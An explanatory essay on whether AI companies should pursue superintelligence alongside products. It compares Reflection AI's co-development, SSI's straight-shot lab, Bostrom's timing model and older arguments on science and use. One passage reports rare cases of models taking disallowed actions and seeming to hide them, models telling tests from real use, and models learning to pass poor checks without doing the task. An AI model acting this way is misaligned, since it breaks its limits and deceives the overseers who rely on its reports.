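# Should Superintelligence Be Pursued as a Scientific Goal Alongside Products?

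## What it means to pursue superintelligence alongside products

Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. No such system exists, but several companies have declared it their aim. While they work towards it, many of them sell AI products such as chatbots, coding assistants and access to their models for other businesses. People in the field disagree about whether companies should combine this research with selling products, and some think the aim itself is a mistake.

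### What counts as superintelligence

Most discussions start from the tentative definition that the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave in a 2014 book: a mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains". *AI as IA* (2025), a paper on using AI to enhance human thinking, quotes the passage at length. Bostrom's earlier definition, in *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), is more concrete about the comparison. It requires an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in fields including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills. Both times he left open how anyone would build it and whether it would be conscious. In 1998 he allowed for a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue.

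The full definition of superintelligence requires outperforming humans in "virtually all domains", so a machine that excels in only one does not meet it, however well it performs. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997 but could do nothing else. Bostrom calls such machines "domain-specific" superintelligence.

Companies and the scientific community do things that no individual could, but Bostrom ruled them out as superintelligences in 1998 because they are not intellects and do worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a real-time conversation. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, sets a much higher bar than Bostrom's by requiring a superintelligence to beat large collectives of experts. It distinguishes this from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly matches a median human on most cognitive tasks. Its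 example is tens of thousands of well-coordinated specialists who spend ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. A superintelligence would reliably do better, and perhaps ten times faster. The example fixes the date because better tools make people more capable, so the human standard would otherwise keep rising.

Reflection AI, a start-up that builds coding systems, uses a narrower definition than Bostrom's. Its *A Path to Superintelligence* (2025) describes an autonomous system that will do most cognitive work on a computer. This covers only the work that people do on computers, and most of that work rather than virtually all of it.

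### From training run to product

A frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, goes through roughly seven steps between the laboratory and the public. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes most of these steps in general terms. Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the AI company Anthropic, is an example for which some dates are known.

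In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and the model gradually learns the patterns in them. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model" that has broad knowledge but is not specialised for any particular task.

Further training gives it one. Developers show the model selected examples of the work they want and use reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs or actions that score well. The score can come from people's preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. Anthropic used this stage to turn Mythos Preview into an assistant that behaves according to Claude's constitution, the company's document of values.

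Developers also evaluate what the model can do and how it behaves, in practice alternating between training and testing. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview (a system card is a developer's published account of how it trained and tested a model) describes tests on several snapshots from the training run, including a version without safeguards, which shows what the model could do if unrestricted. Outside groups, including government organisations, also ran tests. The *International AI Safety Report* warns that test results from before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in real use. One reason is that models have become better at distinguishing tests from real use.

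Internal use is a model's first real use, and it counts as deployment even though no customer is involved. Early signs in training made Anthropic worry that Mythos Preview might damage the company's own computer systems, so it held a 24-hour alignment review, its first, before letting staff use the model widely. Staff got an early version on 24 February 2026, and Anthropic found some of the problems in its safety processes only after staff had started using it. Outsiders generally learn little about internal use.

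In a limited release, a company gives selected outsiders access to a model under conditions. Anthropic's Mythos Preview could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, an ability equally useful for defending and attacking networks. So in April 2026 Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners, for defensive work only. Anthropic chose this restriction even though its safety policy did not require it.

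In a public release, customers usually get more than a model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several models with a chat window, web access and filters on inputs and outputs. A company can vary the filters by customer, so the same model can be in public and limited release at once. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a later model, dated 9 June, describes one set of trained weights (the numbers that make up a model) released in two forms. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with software that detects requests in risky areas, such as cybersecurity and biology, and passes the cybersecurity ones to an older, weaker model. Claude Mythos 5, with the relevant safeguards lifted, went only to vetted partners.

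Once a system is in use, its developers monitor it by collecting feedback and looking for misuse, and they update it. In the early years of its service, OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, reviewed customers' planned uses and capped how much they could generate, according to its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022). Developers can also apply what they learn to the next model. This is the idea behind iterative deployment, in which developers release a series of increasingly capable systems and use the lessons from each to make the next one safer.

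### Alignment and safety research

Alignment is the effort to make an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers and users intend. This takes work because training does not give a model those intentions directly. A base model learns to continue text, so it may answer a question with another question. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, which is not always the behaviour the developer wanted.

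InstructGPT is an early example of the work. OpenAI further trained GPT-3, its 2020 large language model, to do what users asked. OpenAI had begun the project to make progress on long-term alignment problems, with no commercial motive, and then found that paying developers overwhelmingly preferred the resulting model.

Safety research is broader than alignment. It covers any research on preventing harm from AI, including testing, monitoring and protection against misuse. If a thief asks a model for software to break into a bank and the model provides it, the model has done what its user intended. Better obedience would not prevent this, so the developer needs something like the filters around Fable 5. Models also sometimes disobey. Anthropic judged Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far by nearly every measure it had, but in the same system card it reported rare cases of its models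 taking clearly disallowed actions and, even more rarely, seeming to hide them. These are a company's findings about its own product, though it had little to gain from exaggerating the misbehavior.

### How research laboratories came to have customers

In the 2010s the best-known laboratories had almost nothing to sell. DeepMind started in London in 2010 and became part of Google in 2014, and OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015. They published papers and gave demonstrations, many involving systems that played games. Typical examples are Deep Q Networks, AlphaGo, AlphaZero and MuZero, the DeepMind systems that Reflection's team worked on between 2013 and 2020. AlphaGo made front-page news in 2016 when it beat a human world champion at Go, but it was not sold as a product.

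OpenAI changed course in June 2020, when it opened a paid interface that let outside programmers build on GPT-3. It started with a private trial and widened access over the next two years. OpenAI had not entirely planned this change. It had at first thought of GPT-3 as an internal research artefact, so it filtered toxic material out of the training data less aggressively than it might have for a product.

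ChatGPT followed in November 2022 and brought the technology to people who had never written code. 문 (2026), in *출시 3년8개월만에…오픈AI, 활성이용자 10억명 달성*, reported that it gained a million sign-ups in five days, 100 million weekly users within a year, and 800 million by October 2025. It reached a billion in July 2026, about seven months later than OpenAI had hoped, as Google and Anthropic drew customers away. In September, OpenAI put the weekly figure at 1.2 billion, according to the Russian agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026).

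By then the newest models no longer went straight to all those people. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and said that it meaningfully approximated AGI, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026). *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* (Gulf News, 2026) reports that selected cybersecurity and enterprise customers received it first. A day later, OpenAI began opening the model to business customers and to subscribers on its $100 and $200 monthly plans, according to Hall's *OpenAI releasing major upgrade to ChatGPT and Codex with GPT-6 Astra* (2026).

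Other models have not been released. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies. The sources said that many employees no longer believed the strongest internal models could be released safely. This is good evidence of what staff were arguing about in November 2026, but weaker evidence about the models themselves, because outsiders could not examine them.

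### Three questions and four positions

The question of whether companies should pursue superintelligence alongside products combines three questions, and answering one does not settle the others. They are whether superintelligence should be a goal, whether to build products on the way, and how fast either should go.

A firm that sells software for reading X-rays aims to make it read X-rays very well. Its founders can be enthusiastic about AI products and in a hurry to ship them, while thinking that nobody should build a machine that outperforms humans at everything.

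Companies pursuing superintelligence disagree about whether to release products along the way. Reflection believes in "co-designing research and product" and began with a coding system for customers. Safe Superintelligence, which former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and two colleagues started in 2024, planned to release no product until it had built superintelligence.

Speed divides even people who would like to see superintelligence one day. The writers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want a global ban on advanced AI, with no end date. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, reads them as favouring its construction eventually, after some very long delay. Bostrom himself would wait far less. He starts with a deliberately crude comparison between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. Suppose people alive today have 40 years left on average,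 and that a successful superintelligence would bring medicine good enough to raise this to 1,400 years (what people would get if they kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old). Let *x* be the chance that the launch kills everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy whenever

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds for any *x* below about 97%.

Bostrom also considers delay, since the choice is not simply between now and never. Waiting gives safety research time to reduce the risk, but people keep dying of other causes. The best delay in his model depends on the initial risk and how quickly research reduces it. It is longest when research progresses at a moderate pace, because a long wait is unnecessary if progress is fast and achieves little if progress is very slow. Most of the best delays are a few years or less. Under many of the model's settings, he favors moving quickly to AGI and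 then pausing briefly before full deployment.

These results depend heavily on Bostrom's choice to count only the interests of people who are already alive. He notes that in earlier work, where he also gave weight to future generations, he found that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. Someone who accepts his arithmetic but also counts future generations could therefore want to go much more slowly.

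People take four positions on these questions. Supporters of co-development want to pursue superintelligence research and build products from it at the same time, because they expect each to inform the other. Supporters of a laboratory-first approach share the goal but would hold back products until the science is done, so that customers and competitors do not determine the direction of the research. People who believe that safety research is falling behind would slow the work until safety research catches up, whether or not anyone is selling the results. Others would build AI that is useful in medicine, science or office work without aiming at superintelligence.

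## The case for developing the science and the products together

Misha Laskin, who runs Reflection AI, tried pure science and then a business that involved little science before he settled on combining science with products. He described this in March 2025 on Manifold, a podcast hosted by the physicist Steve Hsu. Laskin enjoyed his doctorate in theoretical physics at Chicago, but he had become an expert in a "very narrow sliver of science" and could hardly imagine its impact even decades later. He then looked for the most practical work he could do and started a company that predicted how much stock retailers would need. It brought in money, but he had little feeling for the retailers' problems and found the work unsatisfying.

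Then he saw AlphaGo, which seemed to him the "impactful science" of his own time, and he taught himself the methods behind it. He first took a university post at Berkeley, partly because it was not yet clear that AI would matter commercially. By November 2022 he was at DeepMind, trying to make reinforcement learning work across many tasks instead of one. He tried ChatGPT on the day it came out, decided that language models had already solved that problem, and switched to working on them. A competitor's product had redirected his research, a small example of the influence supporters of co-development have in mind.

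### The argument in steps

Laskin did not argue on Manifold that research and products belong together. That step comes from the plan that Reflection published the same month and from interviews he gave later in 2025. Put together, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Research is most worth doing when its effects arrive within years, not decades.
2. AI research can meet that standard, because language models already have practical value.
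3. Reinforcement learning can take these models beyond human ability, if it has realistic tasks to practise on and a reliable way to check the results.
4. The best tasks and checks come from real work, which a laboratory learns about by building products with its users.
5. *(Supplied)* What the laboratory learns this way speeds its progress towards superintelligence by more than the work of serving customers slows it.
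6. *(Supplied)* The laboratory can go at the resulting pace without unacceptable risk.

Therefore a laboratory that wants superintelligence should develop products alongside its research.

Laskin does not state the two premises marked as supplied, but the conclusion does not follow without them.

Laskin's wish to see results within years reflects his temperament more than a view about how science should work. He acknowledged that he might just have been impatient, and said that some physicists around him could see a great deal of impact in their work. His wish explains why he changed careers, but it is not a reason for a company to sell products.

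The case relies more on reinforcement learning. AlphaGo first learned to imitate human games, then improved by playing until it found moves that experts would not have chosen. The most famous is move 37 of its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Kosner, in *The Race to Unlock Superintelligence*, a profile for Reflection's investor Sequoia Capital, puts the likelihood of a human playing it at 1 in 10,000.

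Laskin expects something similar from language models. Over many attempts at a task, a model occasionally finds a strategy that was not in its human-written training data, and the reward makes it more likely to use that strategy again. Laskin thinks this can go on more or less indefinitely if the checks are sound and the model keeps trying sensible things. If the checks are poor, the model learns to pass them without doing the task properly. Even with sound checks, each further step of improvement tends to take about ten times as much training as the last.

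Suitable tasks are hard to find. Mathematics and textbook programming have large collections of questions with known answers, but Laskin pointed out that nobody has a comparable collection for tasks such as errands in a web browser. Developers would have to be creative about getting the data. Customers are one source, but a laboratory can also pay experts to write tasks, or build simulated workplaces for models to practise in. The argument for developing products alongside the science therefore holds only if customers are a better source than these alternatives.

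By July 2025, Laskin was tying the goal of superintelligence to products. According to TBPN Digest's *Reflection AI's Misha Laskin on Asimov* (2025), a summary of one interview, Reflection's founding idea was to define superintelligence through product rather than in the abstract. Laskin called the pursuit of benchmark scores an "ego play". He argued that a model that excels at olympiad problems may be no good at real mathematics, just as a strong test-taker is not necessarily a great mathematician. He would rather train on real company work and accept lower scores.

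In the same interview, Laskin named checking as the most fundamental bottleneck in AI, and his example is a problem for co-development. To train a model in theoretical physics, a laboratory would need a faithful simulation of what working physicists do. Very few experts could help build one, and Laskin thought the expense would be hard to justify. Companies will pay for better software, so co-development produces plenty of software tasks but few in theoretical physics, which Laskin left because its rewards came slowly. If superintelligence has to exceed people at nearly everything, customers will supply only part of the training material it needs.

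Misha Laskin regards superintelligence as a tractable engineering problem once it is limited to a single company, according to the description of The MAD Podcast's *Ex‑DeepMind Researcher Misha Laskin on Enterprise Super‑Intelligence* (2025). The system would know all of the company's code, and the reasons behind it, as deeply as the company's principal engineer does. The description of No Priors' *Asimov* (2025), a podcast episode from the same week, suggests that superintelligence in an academic sense already exists and that the next step should focus more on users and their problems.

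This makes the link between products and superintelligence much easier to defend, but mostly by changing what "superintelligence" means. A system that understands one bank's software as well as the bank's best engineer would be valuable, but it would not greatly exceed the best humans at nearly all cognitive work. Someone who doubts that products lead to superintelligence in that stronger sense has no reason to change their mind.

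### Reflection's plan

Reflection's plan in March 2025 was to first build a superintelligent system for autonomous coding, then use the same blueprint for all other work done on a computer. The company held that "the evaluations that matter most are real-world evaluations", and that a system's abilities had to provide tangible value to users, whose feedback would guide the next round of research.

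Reflection chose coding because language models learn from text, and code is text. Moving a mouse around a screen is unnatural for them and would require a lot of noisy new data. *Solve coding, solve AGI*, Summify's machine-made summary of Laskin's launch interview, also reports that he compared existing coding assistants to cruise control, with the engineer still driving. Reflection wanted the equivalent of a self-driving car, a tool that would do a job from start to finish, such as moving old software to new infrastructure.

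Reflection expected the abilities behind autonomous coding to "seamlessly transfer" to other computer work. Laskin was more cautious on Manifold, where he said that reinforcement learning ties a model to the environment and tools it trains with. A model trained with a code editor and a browser will master those, but may lose generality and do poorly with unfamiliar tools, just as AlphaGo could not play StarCraft. The two statements are compatible if "blueprint" means a method that Reflection would repeat in one field after another, such as accounting and then design, with new tasks and checks each time. That is a workable business plan, but it is much slower than a coding breakthrough that transfers to everything else, and it makes a coding product weaker evidence of progress towards superintelligence.

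### What became of Asimov

Reflection launched its first product, Asimov, in July 2025. Asimov mainly answered engineers' questions about large software systems rather than writing code, on the theory that engineers lose more time understanding old code than writing new code. According to SiliconANGLE's *Reflection AI’s autonomous coding agent Asimov learns from more than just code* (2025), it read emails, Slack messages, project notes and documentation as well as the code to work out why a system behaved as it did. Many small agents searched for relevant material, and one larger agent combined it into an answer.

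Two features of Asimov made it hard for the product to help the research. Sequoia Capital disclosed that the first release ran on other companies' models while Reflection was still training its own. Users' reactions could therefore shape Asimov's design and the tests Reflection wrote, but they were reactions to other companies' models. Asimov also kept all code and data inside the customer's own cloud, which companies wanted. This meant Reflection could not collect the record of daily use that makes a product valuable to researchers unless customers agreed to share it.

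By March 2026 the product had stalled. Turing Post (2026) found that nobody could join Asimov's waiting list because the link went to a blog post from the previous October. Ioannis Antonoglou, Laskin's co-founder and a former member of the AlphaGo team, told the interviewer that the company was concentrating on building models and that "applications will follow."

Antonoglou gave a technical reason for the change. Reinforcement learning needs a strong base model to start from, and he thought the West no longer had an open-weight one, meaning a model whose weights are published so that anyone can download, run and alter it. Meta's Llama 4 had been a disappointment. The best open-weight models were Chinese, but Kosner reports that Reflection could not credibly offer a system built on one to its likely customers, which were governments and regulated companies. In October 2025, Reflection raised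 $2 billion to train its own model from scratch.

That model, Beam, came out a year later. According to Deutscher (2026), in *Reflection AI open-sources Beam's weights, post-training recipes*, Reflection trained it over two months on several thousand high-end graphics cards and published the weights on 16 October 2026, along with tools for customising them. Beam came close to models four times its size on some tests, but overall it trailed the leading models. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, notes that it scored 30 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, tenth among open-weight models and 16 points behind the best of them.

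Reflection AI still pursues both halves of its original aim. On its research page in mid-2026, the company still called superintelligence "the defining project of our time" and now also promised to make it accessible to everyone. Coding remains part of the work, according to *Open Intelligence for Everyone* (2025, revised August 2026), a post by its investor Lightspeed. But the main product is now the model itself and help with using it. Olson (2026), in *Scoop*, describes the eventual goal as an "AI factory" in which a bank or ministry would combine Reflection's models with its own data and computers.

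Reflection's experience does not necessarily refute co-development. Reflection says it lacked a good enough model to develop a product from, and companies that already had one worked on research and products at the same time. Anthropic launched its coding tool, Claude Code, in February 2025, just before Reflection announced its plan, and Turing Post put the tool's annualised revenue above $2.5 billion a year later. Still, Reflection had said that groundbreaking AI requires co-designing research and product, and it then set the application aside for about a year to build its most important model. Reflection found that the two could compete for the same people's attention.

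### Thinking Machines Lab

Thinking Machines Lab, another start-up, adopted nearly the same principle without the same goal. Led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, it calls itself a research and product company and lists "research and product co-design" among its commitments. It gives three reasons: deployment lets it learn through repeated trials, good products and good research strengthen each other, and products keep researchers "grounded in reality" and focused on the problems that matter most.

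The statement from Murati's company, Thinking Machines, does not mention superintelligence. The company wants capable models, including for science, but it emphasises systems that work with people and that people can understand and adapt, and it objects to an exclusive focus on full autonomy. Another company could therefore accept all of its reasons for co-design and still stop well short of superintelligence.

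Thinking Machines has had a steadier record than Reflection. In October 2025 it released Tinker, a service that lets researchers and companies train existing open models for their own use. In July 2026 it released its own first model, Inkling, with open weights, and made it available on Tinker immediately. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the company was focusing for the time being on customisation rather than on beating OpenAI or Anthropic on benchmarks, though it was already training more powerful successors. The final phase of Inkling's training used data generated by other developers' open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5.

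The sequence fits the co-design principle reasonably well, since Tinker, a product for customising models, came before Inkling, a model made to be customised. But outsiders cannot tell how much the people who built Inkling learned from Tinker's customers. The record therefore shows that a company can run research and products together, but not whether doing so made the research better.

### An older argument about science and use

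People who fund science were arguing about whether research should aim at a practical use long before AI companies were. The most influential statement on the question is *Science, the Endless Frontier* (1945), a report to the US president by Vannevar Bush, an engineer who had directed American wartime research. Bush described basic research as work "performed without thought of practical ends". In his account, it produces general knowledge that applied researchers and industry later use to make medicines, materials and machines. He also warned that applied research drives out basic research when there is pressure for quick results, so governments should protect basic research from that pressure.

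On Bush's view, Laskin's impatience is a poor guide. A physicist who cannot see the use of a result may be doing what Bush would want, and a laboratory that asks its researchers to please customers invites the pressure he feared.

Donald Stokes, a political scientist, replied in *Pasteur's Quadrant* (1997) that Bush had treated two separate questions as one: whether research seeks fundamental understanding, and whether it has a use in view. The answer to each can be yes or no, which gives four combinations.

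| | No particular use in view | A use in view |
|---|---|---|
| **Seeks fundamental understanding** | Niels Bohr on the structure of the atom | Louis Pasteur on fermentation and disease |
| **Does not seek it** | Careful study of particular facts, such as bird-watching | Thomas Edison on electric lighting |

Pasteur is the important case of someone pursuing science and its practical use together. In the 1850s, a manufacturer in Lille asked him why batches of alcohol made from beet juice were going bad. The inquiry helped lead him to discover that living microbes cause fermentation, which was both a practical answer and a foundation of microbiology.

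Stokes's work supports part of the case for co-development. Aiming at a practical use need not harm fundamental research, and it can suggest questions that nobody would otherwise have asked. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is arguably an example. Researchers at Google published it in 2017 and tested it on translation, a service that Google already ran. But Stokes was writing about what researchers aim at, not whether they should have something to sell, and a government laboratory or a university can work on a useful problem without customers.

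There is also a question of whether the pursuit of superintelligence is science or engineering. Laskin said on Manifold that it was still not obvious to him why training on internet text works as well as it does. Kosner compares today's AI with the steam engine, which engineers built and improved long before there was a theory of thermodynamics. Laskin agrees that a comparable theory of AI would be very useful, since theory has helped physicists decide where to run experiments, but he sees no need to wait for one before building reliable systems. This is a fair point about engineering, since Thomas Newcomen's engine was pumping water out of mines in 1712 and Sadi Carnot's founding work on thermodynamics came only in 1824.

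A laboratory could make its models steadily more capable by trial and error and please its customers while understanding intelligence hardly any better than before, which puts some strain on the phrase "scientific goal". Its work would belong in Edison's box, for purely applied research, rather than Pasteur's, for applied research that also seeks basic understanding. Some people think building a thing is the best way to understand it, and Kosner quotes Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, to that effect. But Thinking Machines gives as one reason for its existence that scientists' understanding of the most advanced systems lags, even though a great deal of building went into those systems.

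### How long science takes to become useful

Laskin's "decades" is a reasonable estimate for some science and far too long for other science. Three studies measured the delay in different ways.

James Adams, in *Fundamental Stocks of Knowledge and Productivity Growth* (1990), counted academic papers by field, weighted them by how many scientists in each field an industry employed, and compared the result with productivity in American manufacturing industries. Research took roughly 20 years to show up in an industry's productivity, and roughly 30 when the knowledge came through other industries.

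Edwin Mansfield found a much shorter delay. For *Academic Research and Industrial Innovation* (1991), he asked 76 large American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms said that about 11% of the products and 9% of the processes would have been impossible, or substantially delayed, without recent academic research. On average, the first commercial use of these came about seven years after the research. Mansfield defined recent research as no more than 15 years old, so his method excluded the very long waits that bothered Laskin.

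Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones, in *The Dual Frontier* (2017), traced citations between 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research papers. Chains of citations linked 61% of the patents to an earlier paper, and 80% of the papers that had been cited at least once to a later patent. Most of the chains had two to four links. When a patent cited a paper directly, the paper was about seven years old on average, and longer chains spanned more time. Fields varied widely in their distance from patents, with computer science close and mathematics far away.

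The figures differ less than they seem to, because a firm can start selling a new product long before a discovery has changed the productivity of its whole industry, and a patent may come before any product or never lead to one. AI has been relatively fast, with five years between the transformer paper and ChatGPT. That supports Laskin's belief that someone who wants to see results soon should prefer AI to quantum physics.

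Ahmadpoor and Jones also found that papers cited directly by patents had more influence within science than other papers did, and that patents citing science directly had more influence on later patents. This fits Stokes's view that use and understanding can go together. It does not prove that closeness to use makes research better, because an important discovery will attract both scientists and inventors. None of the three studies compared laboratories that sold products with laboratories that did not, which is the comparison a company would need to choose between the two.

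### What the usefulness of AI can prove

The argument is appealing mostly because AI is already useful. A company can therefore sell products today without waiting for superintelligence, and people who benefit from those products would lose something if the company withheld them. But neither point connects the products with superintelligence, since a company could sell useful AI without ever pursuing it.

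Laskin asked the models of early 2025 to reproduce the three-part derivation at the centre of his doctoral thesis. They managed the first part, which is undergraduate physics, and the second, which is in graduate textbooks. They failed at the third, which had been his own discovery, however he phrased the question. He and Hsu still found such models helpful for summarising what physicists already knew. Laskin expected them to start producing new knowledge within a couple of years, soonest in physics and mathematics, because of better reinforcement learning, not because people liked the summaries.

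The best argument that useful products lead toward superintelligence is probably about code. Much of AI research is writing and running software, so a better coding system can help researchers build its successor. Reflection's plan hints at this when it lists "iterative self-improvement" among the breakthroughs that autonomous coding needs. But a laboratory can get this benefit by having its own engineers use the system. Selling it helps the research further only if outside customers provide something the staff cannot, such as a wider range of problems or money for computing.

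Timing matters more than Laskin acknowledges. On Manifold, he predicted that a language model would be superintelligent in some areas of knowledge work in about two years. If he is right, nobody would have to wait decades for results from a laboratory that sold nothing along the way, so the objection that drove him out of physics hardly applies to it. If superintelligence is 30 years away, the case for selling products in the meantime is much stronger, but what this year's customers want is less likely to have much to do with superintelligence.

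A system's usefulness is very weak evidence that it is safe. Steam engines were useful for the whole century before Carnot, and their boilers killed thousands of people. According to Summify's account of the launch interview, Reflection holds that developing systems with customers is essential to making them safe as well as making them work. Customers are good at noticing when a system spoils their own work, but they are less likely to notice a fault that appears once in a million uses. A customer who wants help with a crime will also not complain when the system provides it.

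## The case for keeping the science in the laboratory first

A laboratory that sells nothing can choose its own problems, but it gives up the early results that Laskin wanted. Ilya Sutskever and Demis Hassabis, two of the best-known people in the field, have argued for that tradeoff. Sutskever runs Safe Superintelligence, which has no products. Hassabis wishes the field had waited, although he runs Google DeepMind, which has many products.

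### Safe Superintelligence

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence (SSI) a month later with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. On its website, SSI calls itself the first "straight-shot" laboratory, meaning it works towards superintelligence without releasing products on the way. It promises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence". The founders pledged "no distraction by management overhead or product cycles" (Fortune, 2024) and said their business model would shield safety, security and progress from short-term commercial pressure.

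The founders planned to advance capabilities "as fast as possible" while keeping safety ahead, so their plan gives little support to anyone who wants the whole field to slow down.

Sutskever compared the "safe" in his company's name, Safe Superintelligence, to nuclear safety rather than to the "trust and safety" teams that moderate content for internet companies, according to GZERO Media's *What is “safe” superintelligence?*. Moderators can remove a harmful post after someone complains, but reactor designers have to prevent the worst accident before it happens. If superintelligence is like a reactor, a laboratory would learn little about the most important dangers from a chatbot's customers. But the nuclear industry also learned from operating plants. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American operators changed how they trained staff and shared reports of faults.

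Investors put $1 billion into SSI in September 2024, at a valuation of $5 billion. Five months later, Fortune (2025) reported that SSI, which had no revenue, was raising at least another $1 billion at a valuation of more than $30 billion.

On 27 July 2026, SSI announced a partnership with the chip maker Nvidia. According to NVIDIA (2026), its investment and its next generation of computers would increase SSI's computing power about tenfold. "We have research that is worthy of scaling up," Sutskever said. The investment was reportedly $5 billion (eWeek, *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment*, 2026). Nvidia had seen SSI's research, which few outsiders have, so its decision to invest is some evidence that the work is promising. But Nvidia also sells the computers, and Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* (2026) suggests that Nvidia will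 probably get its money back when SSI buys them.

SSI still called itself a straight-shot laboratory in that announcement. By then it had raised more than $7 billion and had released no notable models or research papers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence gets access to Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform* (2026).

Rumours of a first model began within days, but Sutskever said nothing. In early August, Gavin Baker, whose fund had invested in SSI, said on a podcast that the company planned to release one that month. On 25 August, Martin Casado, a partner at another investor, Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that he had just been using what would be the most important new model of the year. 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026) traced these hints and noted that Casado had not named the model. Other people linked it to an unconfirmed story that a smaller laboratory had made a breakthrough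 in continual learning, a model's ability to keep learning new skills once in use.

No launch had been reported by early December 2026. If Casado's model was SSI's, a few people have had it in a very limited release, and the public knows nothing reliable about it. Forecasters at FutureSearch had given SSI an 8% chance of releasing or announcing anything in 2026, and a 42% chance of still having shown the public nothing by the end of 2028.

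### Sutskever's arguments for and against the straight shot

In a November 2025 podcast interview titled *Ilya Sutskever*, Dwarkesh Patel asked whether SSI still planned to go straight for superintelligence. Sutskever answered "Maybe" and then argued both sides.

Sutskever's argument for the plan is that a company in the market has to join what he called the rat race, which forces it to make difficult trade-offs. He did not list them, but a company whose rival is about to launch may, for example, cut its testing short or move researchers from an uncertain idea to a feature that customers keep requesting. He would rather keep his researchers out of this competition and "come out only when we are ready".

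He also has a scientific reason. He calls 2012 to 2020 an age of research, in which people tried many ideas, and 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling, in which they trained ever larger models on more data. Companies preferred scaling because more data and computing reliably gave a better model, whereas research might give nothing. So they all scaled, and the field ended up with more companies than ideas. He thinks it most needs a way to make models generalise as well as people do, learning from far fewer examples and reliably applying what they learn elsewhere.

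Sutskever illustrates the problem with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He and Patel agreed that the second student would have the better career, and Sutskever thinks today's models are like the first student, but even more extreme.

Laskin and Sutskever make nearly the same complaint, that high test scores do not carry over to real work. Laskin wants to train models on the real work, which leads him to customers. Sutskever wants a method of learning that needs much less practice at each kind of task, which customers cannot supply. If Sutskever is right, a laboratory with products will keep adding practice tasks to satisfy its customers and have little reason to look for a better method. But if Laskin is right, SSI may be looking for a method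 that its competitors don't need.

The existing methods have worked well so far. Sutskever predicted that they would "go some distance and then peter out", and that a system able to learn as well as a person was five to 20 years away. Ten months later OpenAI, which had been selling products throughout, said that GPT-6 Astra meaningfully approximated AGI. OpenAI's claim doesn't refute him, since he had expected further improvement before any stall, but it makes waiting for a new idea look like a bigger sacrifice than it did in 2025.

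Testing a new idea need not cost much. Sutskever pointed out that AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network he helped create, ran on two graphics processors, and that no experiment in the original transformer paper used more than 64. Building the best possible system from a good idea takes far more, which would explain why SSI turned to Nvidia once it had something to scale up. (He also argues that his rivals have less left for research than their budgets suggest, because serving customers uses up so much.)

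Sutskever's first argument against the straight shot is that superintelligence may take a long time, and a company without revenue can't wait forever. When Patel asked how SSI would make money, he replied that the company was focusing on research and that the answer would "reveal itself". He also thinks it is valuable for the best AI to be out in the world having an effect.

His other argument is that people understand powerful AI only when they see it, and that reading about it is no substitute. He compared this to a young person trying to imagine being old and frail, and said that most people who work on AI can't imagine its future power either.

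This argument had changed his mind over the previous year. He now gave more weight to AI "being deployed incrementally and in advance", and said this might affect SSI's plans. He predicted that once AI is visibly powerful, fierce competitors will cooperate on safety, governments and the public will want to act, and developers will become much more paranoid. He thought people were not yet worried enough because current AI made so many mistakes that it did not feel powerful.

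Patel added that aeroplanes and the Linux operating system became safer mostly because people used them, noticed failures and corrected them, and he did not see why superintelligence would be different. Sutskever did not dispute this. He said that even on the straight shot he would release the system gradually, and that "gradualism would be an inherent component of any plan". The remaining question was what to release first, and he imagines something like a very bright 15-year-old that still has to learn each job.

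Gradual release only partly addresses his own worry. SSI could build a superintelligence in private and then release it in stages, but the first system people saw would already be very powerful. If the goal is to give governments time to prepare, developers have to show weaker systems first.

The public already sees plenty of AI from other companies, so it loses little understanding if SSI, with its 50-odd employees, keeps its work to itself. But it would lose a great deal if every laboratory did so. SSI's researchers can work in peace whatever other companies do, though their restraint does not slow anyone else down.

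Even a laboratory without customers is not completely free of outside pressure, because it has to keep its staff and its investors. While SSI was raising money at a valuation of $32 billion, Meta offered to buy it. Sutskever refused, but Gross, who was then chief executive, left to join Meta. Globes also reports, without naming anyone, that some investors are thought to be pressing Sutskever for progress towards a product.

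### Hassabis's preference for a slower start

Hassabis told the Guardian in August 2025 that he would have kept AI in the laboratory longer if it had been up to him. He said researchers would have done more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes, and might have cured cancer.

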